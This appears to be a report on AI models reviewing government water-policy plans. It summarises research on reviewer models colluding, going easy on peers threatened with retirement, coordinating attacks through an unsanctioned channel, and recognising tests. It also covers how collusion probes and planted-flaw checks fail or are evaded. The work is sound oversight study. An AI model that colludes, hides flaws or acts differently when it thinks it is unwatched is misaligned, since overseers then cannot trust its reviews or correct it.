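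In a much larger set of simulations with programmed agents, collusion mostly changed which papers were accepted, while sabotage lowered the correlation between scores and quality by 0.20. The damage was less clear with language models. In the DeepSeek conferences where every author had the same submission limit, the total value of accepted papers was about 8% higher when sabotage was possible. This may be because authors submitted nothing only 7% of the time, down from 13%, so there were more papers to accept.

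Li and colleagues also calculated how often a paper would meet a friendly reviewer. If the organisers draw $R$ reviewers at random from $N$ candidates, $m$ of whom are the author's allies, the chance of drawing at least one ally is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{R}}{\binom{N}{R}} \;\le\; \frac{Rm}{N}$$

If a ministry draws five reviewers at random from 20 candidates, and two of the candidates are allies of the generator, the chance of drawing at least one ally is 45%. With 100 candidates, still two of them allies, it is 10%. A larger pool helps much less if allies can ask to review each other's work. In a simulated pool of 10,000, a ring of 20 got 0.24% of its papers accepted through collusion when reviewers were assigned at random, but 71% when organisers granted 30% of its members' requests.

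One reviewer that goes easy on the generator does less harm on a panel that lists flaws than at a conference that averages scores, because the other four reviewers can still report the aquifer problem. The ministry should worry more about a reviewer pool made up mostly of one model family, since a random draw could then fill the whole panel with models from the generator's family.

These results count against rewarding a reviewer for an author's failure, but Drexler's proposal can avoid that by rewarding only flaws that people later confirm. In the simulation, a low score helped the reviewer whether or not the paper deserved it, and almost never led to an audit. A reviewer rewarded only for confirmed flaws would gain nothing from inventing one. This is safer, but someone has to confirm the flaws. A hydrologist can check the double counting in an afternoon, but an objection about how farming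 towns will fare in ten years may never be confirmed, so its reviewer may never be rewarded.

### Leniency, resemblance and collusion

In the shutdown experiments, one model decided alone. The peer did not ask for help and could not return the favour. The experiments therefore show leniency without collusion, and the replication found an effect in the same direction, though only in artificial scenarios where the reviewer knew the peer and what was at stake.

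Goel and colleagues measured judges' preference for answers from similar models. A reviewer can favour a familiar argument without knowing who wrote it, so blind review protects less against this preference than against leniency toward a known author. The ministry could distinguish the two by giving a reviewer the same flawed plan many times. Half the copies would contain no information about the author. The other half would name the generator, describe a good working relationship with it and add that the ministry will retire it if the plan fails. If the reviewer reported the aquifer problem in 80% of the plain copies and 60% of the others, the 20-point difference would be leniency. The ministry could test for a preference for familiar style by having another model rewrite the plan without changing its content.

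The ring members in the conference simulation did collude, but the researchers had put them in a ring and listed the inflated score among the permitted replies. In another version, DeepSeek agents chose their own allies and kept between 77% and 86% of their pacts on average, depending on the rules, but the game still offered alliances as an option. The simulation shows that models will carry out a dishonest pact when given one, which is worrying, but it doesn't show that reviewers would come up with one themselves.

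METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a case outside a simulation, in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate their attack on Hugging Face. But those agents came from one company, could write to one another and were hacking rather than reviewing. None of this evidence shows reviewers from different developers agreeing to hide a flaw when they cannot communicate. Yudkowsky expects much more capable systems to do this.

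## Whether collusion can be prevented or detected

A ministry can guard against collusion without knowing how likely it is. It can remove what reviewers would need to collude. It can also plant flaws in plans and check whether the reviewers report them.

### Hiding the models' names

Blind review is the easiest precaution. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* reports a test of it in TRUST, the system in which three AI advocates score political statements. A model's name can reach other parts of TRUST by three routes. The advocates see the fact-checking model's name along with its findings. The supervisor, which combines the advocates' scores, receives their names. If the advocates disagree enough to need a second round, each one also sees the others' names next to their scores and reasoning. The supervisor in this test was a fixed formula, which a name can't influence, so only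 the other two routes mattered.

The test used 30 statements, five runs of each, and four panels. Three panels consisted of a single model playing all the advocates, and the fourth was TRUST's usual mixture of Gemini, GPT and Claude. In one comparison, the advocates saw no names in the second round. In the other, the fact-checker's name was missing too. The outcome was how far advocates gave way to one another:

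$$\text{pull} = \frac{1}{N}\sum (s_2 - s_1)\cdot \operatorname{sign}(\bar{s} - s_1)$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are an advocate's scores before and after it reads the others' views, on a scale from −2 to +2, and $\bar{s}$ is the average of the others' first scores. An advocate that drops from 0 to −1 when the others average −0.5 adds +1 to the sum. The middle columns of the table show the pull with names visible minus the pull with names hidden, so a positive number means that advocates moved more in the others' direction when names were visible.

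| Panel | Names hidden in second round only | All names hidden | Gap between two identical runs with names visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | −0.009 | +0.030 | 0.019 |
| Gemini only | −0.018 | +0.037 | 0.062 |
| GPT only | +0.003 | +0.087 | 0.009 |
| Mixed | +0.003 | −0.031 | 0.037 |

Hiding names only in the second round changed almost nothing. Hiding all of them made the single-model panels give way slightly less and the mixed panel slightly more. The paper concludes that mixed panels are more robust, and that partial blinding can mislead a tester because the effects of the two routes cancel out. But none of the differences is statistically significant. The version with all names visible also ran twice with the same settings, and for the Gemini and mixed panels the two runs differed by more than the supposed effect of hiding the names (last column, calculated from the paper's figures).

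Names also mattered much less than scores and arguments. Even when every name was hidden, advocates on the GPT panel moved towards the others by an average of 0.57 points. The ministry would therefore gain more by collecting each report before the reviewers see one another's than by removing names from a shared discussion.

*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found a much larger effect from a different kind of label. In its debates between copies of the same model, labels showed each copy which earlier answer was its own and which was a peer's. When the two answers differed, one model, Qwen-32B, switched to the peer's answer far more often than it kept its own. The gap between the two rates was 0.608, and it fell to 0.024 without the labels. TRUST's advocates always knew which scores were their own, which may be why hiding model names did so little there. If the ministry's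 generator is also one of its reviewers, nobody should tell it that the plan is its own.

### What blind review can't hide

A reviewing model might still recognise the author of an unsigned plan by its style. Dietrich (2026) accepted this risk when proposing blind review for TRUST in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*. The paper argued that an advocate's role shapes a text of 100 to 300 words more than the model's own habits do, and that a general-purpose model would struggle to recognise the author without special training.

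Classifiers trained for the task can fairly easily recognize which model wrote a text. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on answers from eight models, each from a different family. The classifiers identified the right model 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy was still 56% after another model paraphrased the answers and the researchers removed formatting, capital letters and punctuation. A forty-page plan contains much more text than most of those answers.

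Models acting as reviewers seem much worse at this than trained classifiers. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models to pick a text's author from a list of ten, and they did little better than chance. GPT-4.1 always named itself. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found that results depend heavily on how the question is asked. Models recognised their own writing better when they compared two texts than when they judged one alone, and they tended to claim whichever text they thought was better. But a little training on recognising their own text improved their performance on other versions of the task, and could also make them prefer their own answers when acting as judges.

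Blind review probably hides the author from most current reviewers, especially if they see only one generator's work. The ministry should recheck this whenever it changes a model. It could also have another model paraphrase every plan, but then someone has to check that the paraphrase hasn't changed a figure or dropped a condition.

### Separate reviews, no memory and a random draw

Preventing reviewers from communicating removes the easiest way for them to agree to collude. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, cites an experiment on workplace tasks in which a private channel let AI agents form coalitions at the rest of the team's expense. Separation does less against agents that can guess what the others will do. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies this through *focal points*, options that stand out so clearly that people choose them without conferring, such as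 a famous landmark as a meeting place. According to Cahyono's summary of that work, models from the same family more often made the same choice when they couldn't communicate. Leaving a flaw out of a report may well be a focal point too, which is a reason to choose reviewers from different families as well as separate them.

Cahyono's experiment provides direct evidence for using reviewers without memory. Two agents repeatedly checked each other's work on code. A rule allowed them to accept the work only after reading its complete log, but the log was always too long for the short messages they could send. The agents earned points for correct verdicts, and since the work was usually fine, accepting it usually earned points. Fresh agents began by rejecting everything, as the rule required, but many pairs soon started to accept each other's work anyway. Cahyono counted this as collusion and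 saved 45 such pairs, 15 from each of three models, to see what would make them stop.

Ending the reward didn't stop the agents from colluding. Both agents still accepted in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds, depending on the model, after being told it had ended. Erasing both agents' memories at the same point stopped collusion in all 45 pairs. Erasing only part of the memory, such as the past messages or the agents' private notes, failed in eight of nine combinations of model and deleted part. When one agent was replaced with a fresh one from a different model while the reward continued, the new pair was colluding within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

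A ministry that starts every review afresh, as Drexler advises, would prevent such a habit from forming, provided it doesn't pass on old transcripts. Cahyono also found that collusion stopped at once when complete logs could get through. The agents then accepted deliberately faulty work in only two of 135 cases. They had colluded to get round a rule they couldn't obey, which is less sinister than hiding a flaw for gain. Still, the ministry should avoid setting impossible rules, such as requiring a reviewer to check every well record when the records are too long for it to read.

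Random assignment makes it hard for colluders to count on being on the same panel. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (2020) developed the method for human peer review. The organisers cap the probability that any given reviewer gets any given paper, which also caps the chance that a corrupt arrangement between a reviewer and the paper's author succeeds. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) reports that this reduces the quality of the match between papers and reviewers by 5–15%. The same paper describes a rule against two people reviewing each other's work, which a ministry could apply if several generators also served as reviewers.

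Suppose the ministry draws five reviewers at random from 20 candidates, and ten of the candidates would hide a certain flaw. If the panel reports every flaw that any reviewer lists, this one goes unreported only when all five reviewers come from those ten, which happens 1.6% of the time. With 15 such candidates it happens 19% of the time, and with 20 it always happens. Random assignment therefore protects well against a faction, but not against an aim that every available model shares. It may also leave out the best hydrology reviewer, so the ministry might give that model a permanent place and draw the other four at random.

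### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Reviewers that collude by keeping quiet leave nothing suspicious in their reports, so some researchers look inside the models instead. They train probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) introduced NARCBench, a benchmark for this. The paper's probes were almost perfect in the main tests but worked only partly when nobody had told the agents to collude.

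*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, November 2026) showed that much of this success came from how researchers had tested the probes. Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees of three to eight copies of an open model, Qwen3-14B, which discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between a fair option and a worse one. In 1,000 meetings, some members had secret instructions to push the worse option, and if there were at least two of these colluders, they could also exchange private messages. All the colluders voted for the worse option in 412 of these meetings.

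The study measures monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a random guilty case as more suspicious than a random innocent one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The researchers found three flaws in earlier tests.

NARCBench scored each meeting after the vote, when the result was already visible. A rule that flagged any meeting with a vote for the worse option, without looking inside any model, scored 0.990, but it detected nothing before the vote.

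In the earlier tests, every colluder but no honest agent had received an instruction to collude, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The published type of probe couldn't tell these refusers from colluders, scoring 0.46, and a version of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. They then trained a better probe with refusers among its innocent examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

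When allowed to wrongly flag only 1% of innocent meetings, the better probe caught 86% of collusion attempts, mostly because it could detect the secret instruction. Under the same limit, even a classifier that knew every member's public position in every round caught just 5%. Monitors that read only what agents say in public had little evidence to use, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote.

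Some of the signal survived these corrections. In another set of meetings, the researchers gave all the potential colluders the same instruction, told them the choice was theirs, and trained a probe to tell those that joined from those that refused. This probe couldn't rely on the instruction, because both groups had it. It still separated colluders from refusers with a score of 0.73 after the researchers removed the instruction. In a further test, they trained the collusive goal into the model, so no instruction mentioned it. The better probe distinguished these agents from honestly trained ones almost perfectly (0.995), and the probe trained on choices also did well (0.928).

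No monitor in the study could reliably detect the decision to collude while rarely flagging innocent agents. The best version of the probe trained on choices caught 45% of collusion attempts when it wrongly flagged 1% of innocent meetings, and more training examples didn't help. In the test with trained-in goals, the probe trained on choices flagged no innocent groups but only 14% of the guilty ones. The better probe flagged every guilty group, but also 21% to 28% of the innocent ones.

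Suppose 1,000 panels review plans for a government, and ten of them collude. A monitor that catches 45% of colluding panels and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones would flag four or five of the ten, along with about ten innocent panels. An alarm could justify asking an expert, such as a hydrologist, to check the plan, but the absence of an alarm would be only weak evidence that a panel had not colluded.

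The ministry also has practical reasons not to rely on probes. Probes need access to a model's internal activity, which companies don't usually give to customers who rent a model over the internet. On released records of agents that had begun to collude without instructions, the better probe did no better than guessing. A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89 on those records because the agents had agreed openly in their messages. Blind reviewers don't send each other messages, so the classifier would have nothing to read.

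Some agents in the simulation received the secret instruction but had no private channel and believed they were acting alone. They voted for the worse option in 43% of their meetings, about the same as the 41% for groups that could confer. Preventing reviewers from talking to each other may therefore change very little once they have such an aim.

### Planting flaws

The ministry can also test directly whether reviewers report flaws. The planted-flaw test for choosing a panel works here too, because it requires no access to the models and counts every unreported flaw as a miss, whether the reviewer overlooked it or chose not to mention it.

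Suppose a reviewer catches all $n$ planted flaws. If its true miss rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Thirty catches with no misses show only that the miss rate is probably below 10%, while 300 lower the bound to about 1%. A single miss among the 300 raises it to about 1.6%.

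The calculation needs 300 separate flaws, because repeated reviews of the same flaw may not count as separate tests. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model examined 24 medical prediction models with planted flaws, three times each, and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But the three runs on a given model always agreed, so the 72 runs amounted to 24 tests, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99%. If the ministry reviews 100 flawed plans three times each and misses no flaws, it may be able to conclude only that the miss rate is below about 3%.

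A reviewer with a high average detection rate can also miss every flaw of one kind. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a benchmark's built-in grader that caught 91% of planted errors in medical work but accepted all 38 cases in which someone had deliberately skipped a laboratory check. If the ministry's 300 flaws include 30 of each of ten kinds, even a perfect score leaves a possible miss rate of up to about 10% for each kind. To test for collusion, the ministry should use flaws that colluding models might hide, such as a clause that quietly gives an automated water exchange more power.

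The planted flaws must also be as hard to find as real ones, and they usually aren't. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review descriptions of computer circuits. On the same 42 designs, they missed nine of 504 planted errors and 28 of 504 real ones, most of which other AI models had made while writing the circuits. Mahmud suggests that a planted error often changes one visible symbol, while a real one is surrounded by code that a model wrote to look right. The gap was much wider in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of AI reviewers of ordinary software, where scores were up to 12 times higher on planted errors than on real ones.

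If the ministry's reviewers miss real flaws three times as often as planted ones, a 1% upper bound on the miss rate for planted flaws means a 3% bound for real ones. Planting mistakes taken from real proposals, such as the double counting in the farm-water purchase, would reduce the gap between the two rates.

The test still has to include sound plans, because one of Mahmud's reviewers, Gemini 3.8 Flash, flagged all 114 faulty circuits but also rejected 13% of the correct ones. The ministry should also count a catch only when the reviewer names the actual flaw. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty circuits but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

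The hardest condition to meet is that reviewers can't tell a test from real work. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a finding that one model's internal activity suggested it recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real work, but the ministry can't assume that it will.

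The ministry has some protection if reviewers can't always tell a test from a real plan. Suppose a reviewer reported flaws whenever it believed it was being tested and stayed silent whenever it believed the plan was real. It would need a 99% chance of recognising each test to have even a 5% chance of catching all 300 planted flaws. Test plans that come from the ministry's own files and arrive among its ordinary work should be harder to recognise than benchmark questions.

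Dietrich proposes giving a model the same input twice, once with an explicit sign that someone is monitoring it and once without, to see whether its behaviour changes. If a reviewer reported 95% of the planted flaws with the sign and 80% without it, the ministry should stop using that reviewer. Equal results would be less informative, since the reviewer might suspect a test both times.

### What would count as a guarantee

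A guarantee has to specify what it covers. *The Evaluation Differential* recommends that, when a model may behave differently in real use than in tests, safety claims be limited to what the tests can support. If the reviewer catches all 300 planted flaws, the ministry could say with 95% confidence that this version of the reviewer misses fewer than 1% of similar flaws in similar plans, provided the reviewer behaves the same way in real work as in tests.

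The ministry can make firmer promises about what it controls. Its software can prevent reviewers from exchanging messages, whatever their aims. It can also draw five reviewers at random from 20, so that each candidate has a 25% chance of seeing a given plan. Neither measure rules out collusion, because reviewers with the same aim could each stay silent about a flaw without communicating.

To guarantee that collusion can't hide a flaw, the ministry would need a check that works even if every reviewer is trying to defeat it. Ordinary software can sometimes provide one. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, a majority of AI judges caught 87% of the planted errors, and adding a checker with fixed rules raised this to 97%. A short program could subtract the lost seepage from every proposed water purchase and reject any plan that still falls short of 35 million cubic metres. But someone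 has to think of the seepage before writing the program, and no such program can predict whether the farming towns will recover.

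## What the human decision adds

An official who signs whatever the panel approves gives the public somebody to hold responsible, but doesn't change which plans go ahead. One who sometimes overrules the panel can make the outcome better or worse. Suppose every plan is either sound or flawed. The official departs from the panel's verdict on a share $d$ of plans, and is right in a share $q$ of those departures. The share of correct decisions then changes by

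$$d\,(2q-1)$$

because each departure either corrects a mistake or makes one. If the official overrules the panel on ten plans in a hundred and is right about seven of them, the ministry gains four correct decisions. If the official is right about only three, it loses four. An official who is less accurate than the panel overall can still help, but only by beating a coin toss on the plans where the two disagree.

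### Calling a human when two systems disagree

An older scheme uses human attention only where machines disagree. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2019), which was aimed at life-critical systems, paired a primary AI system with a second one trained separately for the same task, and a person decided whenever their answers differed. In one test, the researchers paired Tesla's Autopilot with a second steering network. Disagreement between the two predicted 90.4% of the Autopilot disengagements that people had classed as challenging.

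The other test is easier to analyse. Two image-recognition networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, labelled the 50,000 photographs in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection. The networks' first-choice labels differed on 23.3% of the photographs.

| Method | First choice wrong | Right label not among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| Both networks combined, no human | 24.4% | 7.8% |
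| Human labels a random 23.3% | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Human labels the 23.3% in dispute | 10.7% | 2.8% |

Combining the networks without a human barely helped, but sending the disputed photographs to a human removed more than half of the errors. Much of that reduction comes from assuming that the human is always right. Such a person would cut first-choice errors by about six percentage points just by labelling the same number of randomly chosen photographs. The other 8.6 points came from choosing the disputed photographs instead. If the human mislabelled one disputed photograph in ten, the error rate would be 13.0% instead of 10.7%.

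The remaining 10.7% are photographs to which both networks gave the same wrong label. About one in seven of the labels they agreed on was wrong. A more skilled human would not reduce these errors, because nobody asks the human about those photographs. If the networks' mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 7.3% of the photographs (0.252 × 0.29), and they would often have chosen different wrong labels.

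Under this rule, a ministry whose five reviewers all overlooked the aquifer would never call the hydrologist. The review pipeline does better here because the official decides on every plan, including those the panel approves unanimously. But the official needs some reason to look closely at a plan that nobody has criticised. The ministry could send the hydrologist a random tenth of the unanimously approved plans. That would catch only about a tenth of the flaws that every reviewer missed, but over time the ministry would also learn how common such flaws are.

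### People with several AI advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people respond when AI advisers agree or disagree. In the main comparison, 260 people recruited online each made 50 yes-or-no predictions about one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. They gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AI systems, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words. Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time.

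Three advisers were better than one for income, where average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and for dating, where median accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. There was no clear difference for reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any subject. In the dating task, the typical participant with three advisers would have done slightly better by copying any single adviser every time.

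The next table covers people with three advisers whose first answer differed from the majority's:

| Subject | Switched to a correct majority: advisers unanimous | Advisers split 2–1 | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: advisers unanimous | Advisers split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

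People were more willing to follow the advisers when they were unanimous, whether they were right or wrong. On income, people gave up a correct answer about four times in five when all three advisers contradicted it. Unanimous advice also raised people's confidence by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, while divided advice lowered it slightly. If all five reviewers missed the aquifer and agreed on the farm-water purchase, an official could therefore feel more confident about it than if the reviewers had disagreed.

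People were also poor at judging when to defer to the majority. When someone's first answer differed from the majority's, exactly one of the two was right, so choosing between them by coin toss would have been right half the time. People's final answers in these cases were right between 46% and 60% of the time across the three subjects and three panel sizes.

A single dissenter made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer. With five advisers, the share who switched fell from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating when one adviser disagreed. This helps when the dissenter is right, like the reviewer who noticed the aquifer. But dissent also made people ignore majorities that were right. On reoffending, the final accuracy of people who had initially disagreed with the majority fell from 67% with a unanimous panel to 37% with one dissenter. When the advisers split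 three to two, the advice no longer improved accuracy on any subject.

These participants spent about a minute on each prediction and could not investigate a disagreement, only weigh one short explanation against another. An official who receives a lone objection about seepage can send the well records to a hydrologist, and after that the number of reviewers who disagreed no longer matters. Tsuchiya and Baba did not measure whether people took longer over divided advice, so a ministry can't use their experiment to estimate how much time officials would need when a panel is split.

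Giving people more detail may not help them tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time and based its advice on several kinds of data. People who saw only its overall recommendation followed it when it was right or overrode it when it was wrong in 61.8% of cases. Adding explanations and a separate recommendation for each kind of data raised this to 66.9%. The improvement came from people following the adviser more often, and they got no better at spotting its mistakes. If they had followed it every time, they would have scored 75%. In terms of the formula above, human judgement lowered the score by about eight percentage points even with the best presentation.

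It may be better to get the human's opinion before showing them any advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that people and AI systems are more accurate together when they judge independently and someone then combines their judgements. A hydrologist in the ministry could estimate the yield of the purchase before opening the reviews. An estimate of 27 million cubic metres would then count as separate evidence against five approvals. If the hydrologist read the approvals first, they might never write the estimate down.

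*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A minister who has already promised farmers a generous purchase is therefore a poor choice to check five approvals of it. The ministry could give that job to someone with no stake in the purchase, and show that person how many planted flaws each reviewer has caught in the past. Several experiments summarised in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people rely more on advisers they have seen or been told are accurate.

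### Choosing between proposals

Unlike predictions about income, choices between policies usually have no right answer. The closest comparison of human and AI judgement comes from AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that, after discussion, a single researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

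To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with scores from researchers who had rated the same proposals but not joined that discussion. The scores matched the preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, which is only narrowly better than chance on so few pairs. The other models were no better than chance.

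This is a reason to leave the choice to a person, but 77% overstates how reliable human judgement is. It applies only to pairs in which somebody had a strong preference. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. An official choosing between two respectable water plans may be closer to that situation. The answer key is also one person's preference, since nobody carried out the proposed research to see which project turned out better, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with that preference.

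The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. In a comment on *TASTE*, a reader objected that neither the researchers nor the models, which couldn't search the web, had the resources to form a considered opinion. More effort did help Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

Two of the models' weaknesses would matter to a ministry. Reversing the order of the proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that neatly answered the question they had been written for, even though the models were instructed not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A reviewer could similarly favour the farm-water purchase because its 40 million cubic metres closely matches the shortage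 of 35 million. The ministry could guard against both weaknesses by varying the order of the scenarios and asking for the expected yield without mentioning the target.

### Humans and AI checking each other's reviews

In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) propose separating writing a critique from deciding how much it should count. They tried this in a small feasibility study, in which people and a model checked each other's reviews of one machine learning paper that the ICLR conference had rejected. The paper's four original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10.

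In one half of the study, ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a critique without a score, and four new researchers read the critique and then scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Two of them never opened the paper. Wang and colleagues suspect that the critique, which listed many strengths and weaknesses, drew all four scores towards the middle. Someone who saw only these scores would not have known that the paper had divided its original reviewers. The same could happen in a ministry if several officials read the same summary before giving their opinions.

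In the other half, the model read the original reviews without their scores and estimated what score each text supported. It rated the text of the review that had given a 3 as closer to a 6, and flagged that review as superficial, inaccurate and misguided. Either the reviewer had been too harsh or the model was too generous. An area chair, the senior researcher who makes the recommendation on a paper, was left to judge which, and again recommended rejection.

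All four human supervisors found this work easier than ordinary reviewing, including the two who consulted the paper. Three thought it improved their judgement, and one thought it made their judgement worse. The chair found the decision neither easier nor harder. In an extra test, the model checked its own critique, found no faults in it and gave the paper an 8. One paper is far too little evidence to show whether mutual checking leads to better decisions, but it does suggest that the ministry should give the plan and the well records, as well as the reviews, to the person who weighs the objections.

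### How much a choice can convey

An official who can only choose among finished drafts has limited influence, even with perfect judgement. Picking one of $N$ drafts conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information about what the official wants, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. With three drafts, the limit is about 1.6 bits. If the official may also combine any two, send any one back or reject them all, there are ten options and the limit rises to about 3.3 bits.

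The information conveyed by an official's choice grows very slowly with the number of drafts, because doubling the number adds only one bit. An official who could read four billion proposals and choose the best would convey 32 bits, about enough to store four letters. A forty-page plan has around 100,000 characters. The generator therefore determines most of the content, such as the compensation for each farm, the order in which farmers sell, and how much discretion the operators of a water exchange receive. This is also a problem for Drexler's open agency model, to the extent that it relies on generating many plans and discarding most of them.

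A one-bit decision can be worth a lot. Rejecting the farm-water purchase takes one bit and could save the ministry up to 400 million euros. A generator that already predicts well what ministries want also needs less guidance. But choosing among drafts can't add what they all leave out, and none of the three scenarios includes repairing the leaking mains.

Feedback can convey much more than a single choice. Suppose the official picks the better of two drafts, the generator uses that choice to write two more, and so on. Each comparison conveys up to one bit, so comparing four billion drafts in pairs could convey up to two billion bits, while choosing one draft from all four billion conveys at most 32. Written comments convey information far more quickly. The comment "Subtract the lost seepage and add a scenario for repairing the mains" has 68 characters. At roughly one bit per character, a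 common estimate for English, it conveys about twice as much as choosing among four billion proposals.

However, somebody has to know enough to write that sentence. An official who only forwards the reviewers' objections adds no information, and in each round of feedback the generator can hide a flaw instead of repairing it. Officials have much of their influence before any model starts work, when they write the question. The floor of 80 litres per person restricts every scenario, including any that the official never reads closely.

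### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

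Article 14 does not apply yet. Its start date for systems that are high-risk because of their use has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

The water pipeline would probably fall outside Article 14 even then. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers safety components in the supply of water, but drafting or reviewing a plan is not a safety function. The amending law limits safety functions to those intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and it excludes systems that only assist users or make a service more efficient. Article 14 would be much more likely to apply if the ministry used the same models to decide which households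 qualify for help with their water bills, because the list also covers eligibility for essential public benefits.

Some systems on the list are exempt too. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* gives the example of a system that does preparatory work before a human steps in, if it poses no risk to people's rights or wellbeing. A company selling AI reviewers could therefore argue that Article 14 doesn't apply to its reviewers because an official makes the final decision. The provider must still register an exempt system, although Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amended law asks for less information.

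That argument has a weak point, because the exemption also requires that the system not materially influence the outcome. If an official approved every plan that the panel approved, that record would be poor evidence that the system meets this requirement. The ministry could record how often its officials overrule the panel ($d$ in the formula) and how often they turn out to be right ($q$).
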